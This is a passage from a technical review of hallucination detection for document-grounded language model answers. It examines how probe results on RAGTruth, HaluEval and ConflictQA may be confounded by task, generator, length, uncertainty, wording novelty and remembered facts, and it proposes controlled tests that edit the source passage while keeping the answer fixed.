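| Adapters, KL penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.890 | 0.005 | 71.2% | 52.8% |

The KL penalty kept nearly all of the improvement in detection while barely changing the model's output. The next-token loss also protected MMLU accuracy but allowed larger changes elsewhere. RAGognizer gives its two losses equal weight, much like the third row, so its models may have kept most of their general ability. But its training text and detection head differ from that row's, so only a direct test could confirm this.

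Obeso and colleagues also report, as an anecdotal finding, that adapters with little restriction sometimes made a model more cautious. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B still named the wrong referee but added that it could not confirm the answer. They saw this effect only when the head read the final layer. It resembles the increase in refusals after RAGognizer's training, although RAGognizer's head reads the middle layer.

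Ridder and colleagues tested one of these adapter probes on document-based answers. Its token-level AUROC on RAGTruth's questions was 70.1%, about 20 points below RAGognizer's. At ranking whole answers, the adapter probe did better than RAGognizer on HaluEval's question answering (94.9% against 90.4%) and on HDM-Bench (76.3% against 72.7%). The two detectors use different language models and different labels, so the gaps don't measure the value of either training method. But a probe that learned to find false details would be expected to score low on RAGTruth, which also counts true details as errors if the documents don't contain them.

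## Signals that come from task, format, topic and length

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of restaurant descriptions and answers to questions, and unsupported text appears in 80% of the descriptions and 20% of the answers. A classifier that recognises only the task, and gives every description one score and every answer a lower one, has an AUROC of 0.80. If we randomly pick one response with unsupported text and one without, there is a 64% chance that the first is a description and the second is an answer, which the classifier ranks correctly. There is a 4% chance of the reverse, which it ranks incorrectly. The other 32% of pairs are ties, which count as half. Within either task, the classifier's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

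For any mix of tasks,

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{a,b} u_a\, s_b\, A_{ab},$$

where $u_a$ is the share of all unsupported answers that come from task $a$, $s_b$ is the share of all supported answers that come from task $b$, and $A_{ab}$ is the chance that an unsupported answer from $a$ outranks a supported one from $b$. Only the terms with $a=b$ compare answers to the same task. In the example, a probe with a modest AUROC of 0.65 within each task would score 0.85 overall if it also ranked every description above every question answer.

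### Task and format in RAGTruth

RAGTruth combines question answering, news summaries and business descriptions, and the descriptions have by far the most errors. In September 2025, Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's test answers, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with published scores of 0.704 for SAPLMA, which is trained on labelled answers, and 0.733 for ReDeEP. ReDeEP is an unsupervised method that combines attention to the documents with a measure of how much the feed-forward networks change the model's predictions.

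For a rule that only flags or doesn't flag,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2},$$

where TPR is the share of unsupported answers that it flags and FPR is the share of supported ones. The published figures imply that 123 of the 150 descriptions contained unsupported text, compared with 103 of the 300 other answers. The rule therefore flags 54% of the unsupported answers and 12% of the supported ones, which gives 0.71.

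ReDeEP scored much lower on each separate task than it did overall. It scored 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where it did worse than guessing.

The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise these prompts from Llama 2 7B's final-layer state at the last token, and it did so with an AUROC of 1.0. A probe for unsupported text could therefore use the format, although this doesn't prove that trained probes do. Their logistic regression for unsupported text scored 0.795 over all three tasks but only 0.64 to 0.69 within individual tasks. It still scored 0.08 higher than a rule based only on the task, so it had learned something besides the task.

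### Separating task from generator

Rathmayr and colleagues report a much smaller effect of task. Their best observer probe scored 0.894 on the pooled test set and averaged 0.859 over the three tasks.

However, each of these task scores still pools six generators with very different error rates. In the test set, the share of business descriptions containing unsupported text ranges from 23% for GPT-4 to 92% for Llama 2 13B. A classifier given only the name of the model that wrote each description would score 0.83, calculated from the published figures, which is not far below the probe's 0.880. With error rates from the whole corpus, the same kind of classifier would score roughly 0.73 on questions and 0.78 on summaries, compared with the probe's 0.858 and 0.838. An observer might recognise generators by their style, but Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test for this.

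Scoring each generator separately avoids this problem but pools the three tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues also calculated the task rule's score for each generator, which allows a comparison on the same test answers.

| Generator | Task rule, AUROC | Observer probe, AUROC | Within-group AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.77 |
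| Llama 2 13B | 0.809 | 0.916 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.886 | 0.84 |

The last column assumes that the probe ranks every business description above every other answer. It gives the AUROC that the probe would then need on pairs of descriptions and pairs of other answers to reach its overall score. This AUROC is 0.77 to 0.84 for the four open generators, so recognising the task and the generator can't explain the probe's results.

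The evidence is much weaker for GPT-4. Only 42 of its test answers contain unsupported text, and 35 of those are business descriptions, so a probe could come close to 0.811 by recognising the task. Separate scores for each combination of task and generator would help show how much signal remains, but GPT-4's scores on the other tasks would rest on only seven answers with unsupported text out of 300.

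### Length

Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so length predicts the label even if every sentence is equally reliable. A probe can learn length from a mean-pooled state if the hidden states of tokens late in an answer differ systematically from those of earlier tokens.

Rathmayr and colleagues report that ranking RAGTruth's test answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. Within tasks, the AUROC is 0.712 for question answering but only 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for business descriptions. Length therefore helps predict unsupported text in question answering, but some of its overall score comes from differences between tasks.

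Rathmayr and colleagues then divided the answers into ten groups by length and compared only answers in the same group. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its ranking. This control doesn't remove the effects of task or generator, because answers of similar length can still come from different tasks and generators.

To control for length, *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides a detector's test outputs into four equal groups by length and also reports each group's error rate. The share of outputs with errors rises from 45% in the shortest group to 70% in the longest, but the detector's AUROC stays between 0.955 and 0.980. It drops to 0.865 on the longest tenth of outputs, a group of only 31.

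Answer length can also affect the labels. Some researchers label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. If the reference is "1889", the answer "1889" scores 1. In "Workers completed the Eiffel Tower in 1889", one word out of seven matches, which gives a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.25, so this answer is labeled wrong even though it is just as correct.

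*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how the choice of labels changes detectors' scores on questions answered without documents. One detector, based on how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, had an AUROC of 0.925 on Mistral 7B's answers with ROUGE-L overlap labels but 0.678 with labels from a language model. Simple answer-length statistics matched or beat several more complex detectors. These detectors weren't trained probes, but a probe trained on overlap labels could also learn to rely on length. RAGTruth's human labels avoid this particular problem.

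### Why results on RAGTruth disagree

The two sets of RAGTruth results are closer when the test sets match. On Llama 2 7B's answers to all three tasks, the scores are 0.795 for Dubanowska and colleagues and 0.842 for Rathmayr and colleagues. The task scores are further apart, but Dubanowska and colleagues' within-task scores of 0.64 to 0.69 are for one generator, while Rathmayr and colleagues' scores of 0.838 to 0.880 are for six generators pooled.

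Several differences in method could account for the rest. Dubanowska and colleagues used only the last token's hidden state and about a sixth as many training answers, all from one generator. Rathmayr and colleagues also limited their probe's capacity to reduce overfitting. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time on answers from the same generator.

The way Dubanowska and colleagues calculated AUROC may also have lowered their scores. For logistic regression, the published AUROC equals either the precision or the recall to four decimal places on every task. Several other classifiers that flagged every answer have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Both patterns would arise if AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying probabilities. The score would then depend on the decision threshold and could be low even when the probabilities rank the answers well.

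A third result is harder to reconcile with the others. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors, including SAPLMA and DRIFT, on 500 RAGTruth answers, and all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57. DRIFT is a linear probe on the differences between mean-pooled states from four upper layers, with a tuned penalty on large weights, so neither last-token pooling nor a lack of capacity control explains its failure.

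The small sample probably contributed. An 80/20 split leaves 400 answers to train on, while DRIFT's input has 49,164 numbers. About 31 of the 100 test answers contain unsupported text, so the standard error for a detector at chance is about 0.06. An error that large would hide a weak signal but not one as strong as 0.85. The sample may also have lacked business descriptions, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as news and question answering.

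Another possible cause is a mismatch between answers and labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but RAGTruth's human labels apply to stored answers from six older models. If the test paired new answers with those labels, even a perfect detector could score near 0.5. Repeating the test with the stored answers would rule this out.

### Constructed answers in HaluEval

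Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, without further training. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. For three of the four observers, the probe did better on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's. Probes usually do worse on a dataset they weren't trained on, so HaluEval's constructed answers may be easy to recognise.

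Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure this with a text-only baseline that scores answers by their word overlap with the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on *HaluEval*, but because it uses the reference answer, this result doesn't show that wrong answers have a recognisable style. The baseline is relevant to detectors whose prompts include both the correct and the wrong answer, a setup Hussain and Kantarcioglu say is common, but Rathmayr and colleagues' observer read only one answer at a time.

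Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned text classifier is better evidence, because it was almost perfect on *HaluEval* without using a reference answer or hidden states. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.984 to 0.986 for its hidden-state detector on this benchmark, but given the classifier's result, a score like that doesn't show that hidden states add anything.

Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on *HaluEval*, so it could learn cues specific to that dataset. A probe trained only on RAGTruth could benefit only from cues that work in both datasets. Length may be one such cue. On RAGTruth, it has an AUROC of 0.712 for questions but is nearly useless for summaries, and the probes also transferred much better on questions than on summaries. A length-only score for *HaluEval* would be a simple check, but Rathmayr and colleagues don't report one.

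### Transfer between tasks

If a probe relies on cues specific to its training task, it should fail on other tasks. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on each of their three tasks, using equal amounts of data, and tested them on the other two. The table gives F1 for whole answers, and its last column gives the F1 from flagging every answer.

| Test task | Trained on news | Trained on conversations | Trained on restaurants | Flag everything |
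|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Conversations | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Restaurants | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Probes transferred between tasks with mixed results, though CH-Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of transfer. On news summaries, probes trained on other tasks did almost as well as the one trained on news, and far better than flagging everything. On conversations and restaurants, transferred probes were no better or barely better than flagging everything. Training on a mixture of the two other tasks didn't help much on any of the three.

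The score of 0.06 may be mostly a threshold problem, like the same researchers' low score on edited summaries. A probe trained on news, where errors were rarer, might rank the restaurant descriptions fairly well but still score nearly all of them below the threshold.

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) reported AUROC results that depended heavily on how they divided the text. They trained logistic regressions on Llama 2 7B's hidden states from either its answers to questions or its news summaries. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. One version of the classifier scored complete spans that were already known to be entirely supported or unsupported, and the other scored windows of eight tokens. The table gives AUROC at layer 28.

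| Text scored | Tested on | Trained on questions | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete spans | questions | 0.914 | 0.847 |
| Complete spans | summaries | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| Eight-token windows | questions | 0.973 | 0.588 |
| Eight-token windows | summaries | 0.577 | 0.952 |

A classifier trained on questions did as well on summaries as one trained on summaries when both were given complete spans, but it barely transferred when given windows. Complete spans are an easier test because the annotations already mark where each error begins and ends. Supported and unsupported spans might also differ in length, which could help a classifier on both tasks.

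The very high window scores within a task may also be misleading. Matys and colleagues used eight-token windows that moved forward one token at a time, so neighbouring windows shared seven tokens. Their hidden-state classifiers for Llama 2 7B scored 0.94 to 0.98 in cross-validation, but only 0.68 to 0.74 on a different dataset for the same task and 0.57 to 0.71 on the other task. Most of the loss therefore came from changing the dataset rather than the task. If windows from one answer appeared in both the training and validation data, the classifiers could have scored well by recognising the answer.

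Dubanowska and colleagues found almost no transfer in either direction between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Logistic regression scored 0.51 on SQuAD when trained on RAGTruth, compared with 0.69 when trained on SQuAD itself. When trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, it scored 0.45. The labels also differed in meaning. A language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing each one with a reference, so an unsupported but harmless addition could count as an error in RAGTruth but not in SQuAD.

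Their tests between RAGTruth's three tasks provide less evidence about transfer. At the layer they used, logistic regression reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on and 0.45 to 0.56 on the others, so there was little performance to lose. If they calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions, a probe that flagged everything on the new task would also score 0.5, even if its underlying scores ranked the answers well.

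### Topic

Topic, like task, can act as a shortcut. *HalluScan* (2026) gives an extreme example from questions asked without documents. Small models wrongly answered 93% of the questions in one dataset, 74% in another and 2.5% in a third. If a benchmark pooled the three in equal numbers, a classifier that recognised only the dataset would score 0.91. The detectors in the paper averaged 0.55 to 0.66 within the separate datasets.

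Some detectors also work better on particular subjects. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compares three statistics calculated from a model's internal states. The two based on hidden states did best on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe errors. The third, based on attention, did best on history and counting, at 0.75 and 0.65. These statistics need no training, so the differences can't come from learning which topics have more errors. The differences suggest that errors on different subjects affect the internal states differently.

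There may be no published test that isolates the effect of topic on probes for document-based answers. Azaria and Mitchell held out one topic at a time when testing on true and false statements, and the same method would work here. For example, researchers could train a probe on news summaries about politics and business and test it on summaries about sport. RAGTruth's standard split keeps test inputs out of the training data, but both sets can still cover similar subjects.

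### Controls for a sound test

The simplest control is to train classifiers on the suspected cues alone. For RAGTruth, this would mean separate classifiers for task, generator and answer length, plus one that combines all three. By calculation, a rule that used only the generator and whether an answer was a business description would score about 0.84 on the pooled test set. That makes 0.84 a more demanding baseline than 0.5 for the probe's score of 0.894. Researchers should also compare answers within each combination of task and generator, average the results, and report the number of errors in each group.

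Hussain and Kantarcioglu run permutation tests, which compare a detector's score with its scores on shuffled labels. These tests can show whether a detector has learned more than the differences between tasks, but only if researchers shuffle labels within each task. In the opening example, shuffling all the labels together would reduce the task-only classifier's AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.5, making 0.80 look like a real success. Shuffling within each task would preserve the two error rates, so the classifier would still score 0.80, showing that it had learned only the difference between the tasks.

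Transfer tests need the same definition of support in both datasets and should calculate AUROC from the probe's scores. If the application needs a yes-or-no decision, researchers can choose a new threshold on a small labelled sample from the new task and report that result separately. All windows and answers based on one source should stay on the same side of the split.

Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend testing whether detectors respond correctly to logical changes such as negation. They cite earlier work in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test statements. For example, a passage that gives 1889 as a tower's completion date supports "Workers completed the tower in 1889" but contradicts "Workers did not complete the tower in 1889." A probe that had learned to associate "not" with errors would wrongly flag a negative sentence that the passage supports.

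Changing the source while keeping the answer fixed controls for the most cues. If researchers replace 1889 with 1899 in the passage, the answer "In 1889" becomes unsupported, but its task, topic, length and wording stay the same. A probe that relied only on those cues would give the answer nearly the same score before and after the edit. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes did well on altered sources, but many of the restaurant edits changed several attributes at once, and changing one detail at a time would be a harder test.

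## Uncertainty, new wording and remembered facts as rival explanations

Even when two answers share a task, topic and length, the unsupported one often differs in other ways. The model may be less certain of it, its words may be missing from the documents, or it may contradict what the model learned in training. A probe could score well by detecting any of these differences. The table shows how four ideal detectors would treat statements about the Eiffel Tower. The passage gives 1889 as the completion date except in the third row, where it wrongly gives 1899.

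| Text in the answer | Support | Uncertainty | New wording | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in time for the World's Fair" (true, but not in the passage) | flag | pass if the model knows it well | flag | pass |
| "Builders finished it in 1889" (paraphrase) | pass | may flag | flag | pass |
| "In 1899" (copied from the wrong passage) | pass | pass | pass | flag |
| "The Champ de Mars stands on the Eiffel Tower" | flag | probably flag | mostly pass | flag |

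### Uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is the average log-probability of the answer's $n$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

A four-token phrase with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has an average log probability of −0.48, compared with −0.11 if all four are 0.9. Perplexity, another common measure, is $e$ raised to the negative of this average, so it ranks answers the same way.

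CH-Wang and colleagues used the average log-probability as a baseline for their probes. The table gives F1 for whole answers.

| Method | News summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned random flagging | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On news summaries, log-probability gives about two thirds of the probe's improvement over random flagging. It also scores higher than the expert annotator (0.55). CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that confidence is probably an important feature, though perhaps not the only one.

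Log-probability barely beats random flagging on the other two tasks, but it may still carry some signal there. When 70% of answers contain errors, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.82, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 can hardly improve on that. AUROC would give a clearer comparison.

Later tests measured uncertainty in observer models, which had not written the answers. In *CORTEX*, token probability had an AUROC of 0.47 on RAGTruth's questions with all three observers, slightly worse than guessing. For whole answers, its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.61. Bouke scored sentences from all three RAGTruth tasks, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67 across six observers.

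Ridder and colleagues report a token-level AUROC of 64.6% for perplexity on RAGTruth's questions, compared with 90.3% for their detector, RAGognizer. The perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.47 in *CORTEX*. Both tests used Qwen3 observers, though of different sizes, and the two papers' measures rank single tokens the same way. Ridder and colleagues may have averaged perplexity over several tokens, which could explain the difference.

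Averaging could help because many tokens in an unsupported phrase are easy to predict. In "in time for the World's Fair", a reader might be surprised by "World" but almost certain of "Fair", and annotators mark both as unsupported. A supported sentence can also contain unlikely tokens where several wordings would work. Token probability would then be a poor detector even if the model was uncertain when it began the unsupported phrase.

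For the same reason, a probe can outperform token probability and still be detecting uncertainty. Attention can carry information about the earlier choice forward to "Fair", so the hidden state there may reflect uncertainty about the whole phrase. Hidden states can also separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. A model that gives equal probability to "completed in 1889" and "finished in 1889" is uncertain about the words but not the date.

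Semantic entropy tries to measure only uncertainty about meaning. Researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Five answers that all give 1889 in different words have an entropy of 0. If three give 1889 and two give 1899, the entropy is 0.67. In the tests by Ridder and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 68.0% on RAGTruth's questions, compared with 87.4% for RAGognizer's answer-level score. The semantic entropy figure comes from only 100 prompts, so it is imprecise.

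A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. Rathmayr and colleagues list a published AUROC of 0.809 for such a probe on one Llama model's RAGTruth answers, about the same as the 0.803 for SAPLMA, which is trained to detect errors rather than uncertainty. However, the Llama model seems to have been Llama 2 13B, and Dubanowska and colleagues' rule of flagging every business description also scores 0.809 on that model's answers, so both probes could have been recognising the task.

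Combining uncertainty with another cue can also beat uncertainty alone. If two cues are independent and normally distributed, with AUROCs of $A_1$ and $A_2$, the best combination scores

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\Phi^{-1}(A_1)^2+\Phi^{-1}(A_2)^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An uncertainty score of 0.65 and a length score of 0.66 would together give 0.71, with no information about the documents.

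A better test holds uncertainty constant. Researchers could divide tokens or answers into ten groups by log-probability and calculate the probe's AUROC within each group, as Rathmayr and colleagues did for length. Bouke used a related control for a detector that measures how much the documents change a sentence's probability. Adding this measure to a classifier that already used perplexity and length raised AUROC by 0.117 (95% interval 0.082 to 0.153), so it contains information about support that perplexity and length do not. The same comparison would be useful for a hidden-state probe, especially if the baseline also included semantic entropy.

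### New wording

Additions usually bring in words that the documents don't contain. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with lexical novelty, the share of an answer's word sequences that are missing from the source:

$$\nu = 1-\frac{\text{number of the answer's sequences found in the source}}{\text{number of sequences in the answer}}.$$

They calculated novelty for sequences of one, two and three words and used the highest value. If the passage is "Workers completed it in 1889", the contradiction "Workers completed it in 1899" has a novelty of 0.33, because only one of its three three-word sequences, "it in 1899", is new. The supported paraphrase "Builders finished it in 1889" has a novelty of 0.67. A detector based on novelty would therefore rate the paraphrase as more likely to be unsupported than the contradiction.

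The probes of O'Neill and colleagues don't simply calculate this number. A novelty classifier trained on their CNN and Daily Mail summaries had an F1 of 0.78 on that dataset but only 0.42 on BBC summaries, while the hidden-state probe lost very little performance when transferred between the two datasets. But a hidden state could represent novelty more abstractly, for example by distinguishing a new subject from a new word for the same subject. Such a signal might transfer well.

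The researchers ran their probe on a million ordinary 256-token passages to see what else it responded to. The lowest scores, which indicate supported text, went to repetitive passages, including repeated phrases in gaming and medical texts, quotations in forum posts, and formulaic language in technical and religious documents. The highest-scoring passages had no consistent pattern.

This result fits both the support and novelty accounts, because a sentence that repeats an earlier one has no new wording and the earlier text also supports it. The highest scores could have been more informative, since a cluster of contradictions there would have favoured support and a cluster of abrupt changes of subject would have favoured novelty.

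O'Neill and colleagues then changed the hidden states directly, a technique called steering. They used Gemma 2 2B to summarise news articles and added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the hidden state at layer 10, once, at the start of each summary:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}+\alpha\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

This changes the probe's logit by $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, so a positive $\alpha$ moves the probe's output toward "unsupported" and a negative one moves it toward "supported". They generated 128 summaries at each strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each contained unsupported text.

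| Steering strength | Unsupported text | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = +60$ | 86% | below 5% |
| $\alpha = -60$ | 35% | 84% |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Because the researchers changed only the hidden state, the experiment shows that moving along this direction changes how the model writes. But it doesn't show that the direction represents support, because a direction that represented new wording would have much the same effect. Pushing against it would make the model repeat text, and a repetitive summary contains less new text that could be unsupported.

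Steering could change the error rate simply by changing how much the model repeats itself. Suppose that, at every steering strength, 25% of repetitive summaries and 89% of other summaries contain unsupported text. If 84% of summaries are repetitive, 35% of all summaries will contain unsupported text, compared with 86% if only 5% are repetitive. The 25% and 89% rates are invented, and the published repetition rate may not be a share of summaries.

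Comparing steered and unsteered summaries with equal amounts of repetition would separate the two effects. Steering with random vectors of the same length would also help, since any large enough disturbance might make a small model repeat itself.

ContraTales tests the novelty explanation better because both endings of each story introduce new words. For example, a story about a bald man may mention neither scalp oil nor a haircut before the final sentence. Lexical novelty had an F1 of 0.66 on this dataset, about what flagging every story would give. The probe did only slightly better on Gemma 2 9B, with an F1 of 0.75 (0.70 in the same paper's layer-by-layer results). Its F1 of 0.84 on Gemma 2 27B is stronger evidence that hidden states contain more than lexical novelty.

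The ContraTales probes were trained on ContraTales labels, while the steering experiment used a probe for a different, smaller model and tested it on news. The transfer tests covered only the two news datasets. Applying a news-trained probe to ContraTales without retraining would show whether a direction learned from invented details can also detect contradictions.

Novelty could also explain why probes detected added errors more easily than contradictions in edited summaries. On RAGTruth, the document-sensitivity classifier that Bouke tested detected both about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.770 for additions and 0.777 for evident conflicts. This shows that detectors need not be better at finding additions. However, the classifier used changes in token probabilities along with perplexity and length, so the result doesn't show that hidden-state probes detect both kinds equally well.

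### Remembered facts

A detector that compared answers only with a model's memory would fail when the documents contradict that memory. If a passage dates a tower to 1899 but the date in the model's memory is 1889, the detector would flag the supported answer (1899) and pass the unsupported one (1889). Its AUROC on such cases would be below 50%.

Ridder and colleagues tested this with ConflictQA, a question-answering dataset in which the supplied text can agree or disagree with a well-known fact. The table shows answer-level AUROC in percent. MiniCheck, LettuceDetect and the DeBERTa entailment model classify text without a hidden-state probe. The probe from Obeso and colleagues was trained on labels for factual truth and includes adapters.

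| Detector | Documents contradict memory | Documents agree with memory | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 93.8 | 96.1 | 69.3 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | 85.1 | 97.4 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity | 82.7 | 81.3 | 61.8 |
| MiniCheck | 95.4 | 98.1 | 68.5 |
| DeBERTa entailment | 93.4 | 97.4 | 63.5 |
| LettuceDetect | 93.5 | 96.6 | 30.9 |

RAGognizer's score drops only 2.3 points when the documents contradict memory, so memory alone can't explain it. The truth-trained probe's score drops 12.2 points, which suggests that it relies more on remembered facts. But it still scores far above 50%, so the documents must also influence it, even though its training labels did not depend on them.

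No answer in the column without documents can have documentary support, so the labels there presumably measure truth rather than support. RAGognizer's 69.3% could come from remembered facts or from the style of the answers. MiniCheck scores almost the same, although it too contains a pretrained language model and could be drawing on some remembered facts.

The high scores with documents aren't specific to hidden states either. All three text-based checkers score at least 93%, so the errors seem easy to find by comparing the answer with the passage. Perplexity also does well. An observer gives an answer a higher probability when the passage contains it, so perplexity measured with the documents partly reflects support. Because perplexity does well, ConflictQA doesn't rule out uncertainty as an explanation for RAGognizer's success.

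Ridder and colleagues also assume that the models know facts from the most popular Wikipedia articles, but they don't check each fact. If a model doesn't remember a fact, a passage that contradicts it doesn't conflict with the model's memory. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which a model knows something only if it gives the same answer to several paraphrased questions and rejects the alternative. This rule still doesn't fully prevent a model from simply agreeing with the question's wording.

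How the false passage is written also affects how often models answer from memory instead. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept to their remembered answers 47% of the time in an earlier study that only swapped names in a passage. In the study that produced ConflictQA, which used fluent passages written to support the false claim, models followed the passage 96% of the time. A harder test of the memory account would use conflicts in which the model often keeps to its remembered answer.

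*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a probe to predict, from the hidden state of a single retrieved statement, whether that statement conflicts with the model's memory. The training data came from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs facts with altered versions. Across three models, the probe's accuracy was 97% to 98% on MQuAKE's test data and 80% to 89% on three other datasets.

These probes did not check answers against documents, but their success means that a support probe could use conflict with memory as a cue. They may instead detect falsehood, because "conflicts with memory" and "false" are the same label in the example of a true fact and its altered version. Researchers could separate the two by testing facts that a model hasn't learned and falsehoods that it learned as fact.

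### Decodable information and information the model uses

Information is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the hidden states. A model uses the information if changing only that information changes what the model writes. A hidden state can contain decodable information that later layers do not use.

The observer models in Rathmayr and colleagues' study may be an example, since probes on their hidden states ranked answers much better than the models' own verdicts did. But the prompt was not tuned, which could also explain the gap.

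*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* shows that decodable information can be useful to a larger system. The researchers marked the statements that their conflict probe flagged, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to pay more attention to the marked statements. F1 on a test of faithfulness to the documents was 74.4 with these marks, 61.7 without a probe and 60.3 with random marks. Fine-tuning taught the model to use the marks, so the result doesn't show that the original model used the same information when it answered.

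Steering and similar interventions test more directly what a model uses, but their effects can be hard to interpret. Researchers had identified some attention heads that favour the documents and others that favour memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Changing one head therefore may not reliably push a model towards either source, and the combined effect of several changes isn't the sum of their separate effects.

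A more specific test would remove the probe's direction from the hidden state,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\mathbf{w},$$

and then ask the model whether an answer is supported. If its verdicts got worse while its judgements of grammar and topic stayed the same, that would be evidence that it uses this direction to judge support. If nothing changed, the model might still be using another copy of the information elsewhere.

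A detector only needs information about support to be decodable from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. Even proof that the model uses this information wouldn't show that a particular probe relies on it, since the probe could still rely on uncertainty or new wording. To test what the probe relies on, researchers need to change the relation between the answer and its source and observe the probe's score.

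### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the source

The most direct test is the one that also controls for task, topic and length: edit the documents and leave the answer alone. With original documents $d$, edited documents $d'$ and answer $a$, the probe's score for token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta s_i = s_i(d',a)-s_i(d,a).$$

If the edit removes the support for one phrase, the score should rise on that phrase and stay about the same on the rest of the answer. A mean-pooled probe gives only one score per answer, so it can show whether the score changes but not which part of the answer changed.

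A better design changes support and wording separately. Replacing a date in the passage changes both, because the answer's date is then unsupported and also absent from the passage. Suppose the answer is "Workers completed the Harrow Tower in 1889." The tower is invented, so the model can't have learned its date in training.

| Passage | Supports the date? | Contains "1889"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Workers began the tower in 1887 and completed it in 1889." | yes | yes |
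| "Workers began the tower in 1889 and completed it in 1891." | no | yes |
| "Workers began the tower in 1887 and completed it two years later." | yes | no |
| "Workers began the tower in 1887 and completed it in 1891." | no | no |

A support probe should give the date a high score with the second and fourth passages, while a detector of new wording should give it a high score with the third and fourth. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the support probe's score should not rise until the third digit of "1889", where the answer first differs from "1891".

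Uncertainty is harder to separate from support in this design, because a capable observer will also give "1889" a lower probability when the passage dates the Eiffel Tower's completion to 1891. Facts that the observer remembers can help separate the two. If researchers remove the completion date from the passage, the observer may still give "1889" a high probability from memory. The score of a probe that detects missing support should then rise sharply, while the score of an uncertainty or memory detector should barely change.

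Any edit can also change the score for unrelated reasons, such as by shortening the prompt. Researchers can control for this by making an equally long edit to an irrelevant sentence. If the score on the date rises from 0.10 to 0.70 after the relevant edit but only to 0.15 after the irrelevant one, losing support raised it by about 0.55.

Bouke ran a version of this test on RAGTruth, using token probabilities instead of a hidden-state probe. An observer scored each fixed answer with all the documents, with none, and with each of five chunks removed in turn. For each sentence, the method then found the chunk whose removal lowered the average log-probability most:

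$$\text{drop} = \max_k\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln p_i^{\text{all}}-\ln p_i^{\text{without }k}\right].$$

The selected chunk was usually relevant. Three annotators examined the selected chunks for 120 supported sentences and judged that 58% fully supported the sentence and 82.5% supported it at least partly. In a separate sample of 556 sentences, a language model judged that 88.1% of the selected chunks at least partly supported the sentence, compared with 16.4% of randomly chosen chunks. The observer's probabilities therefore respond to specific evidence, not just to the presence of a document.

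The size of the drop was less successful as a detector, with an AUROC of about 0.71. Bouke describes two reasons it can fail. If two chunks support the same sentence, removing either one has little effect. Removing a chunk on the same topic can also affect an unsupported sentence. A probe test would need to remove every copy of the evidence while keeping the topic the same.

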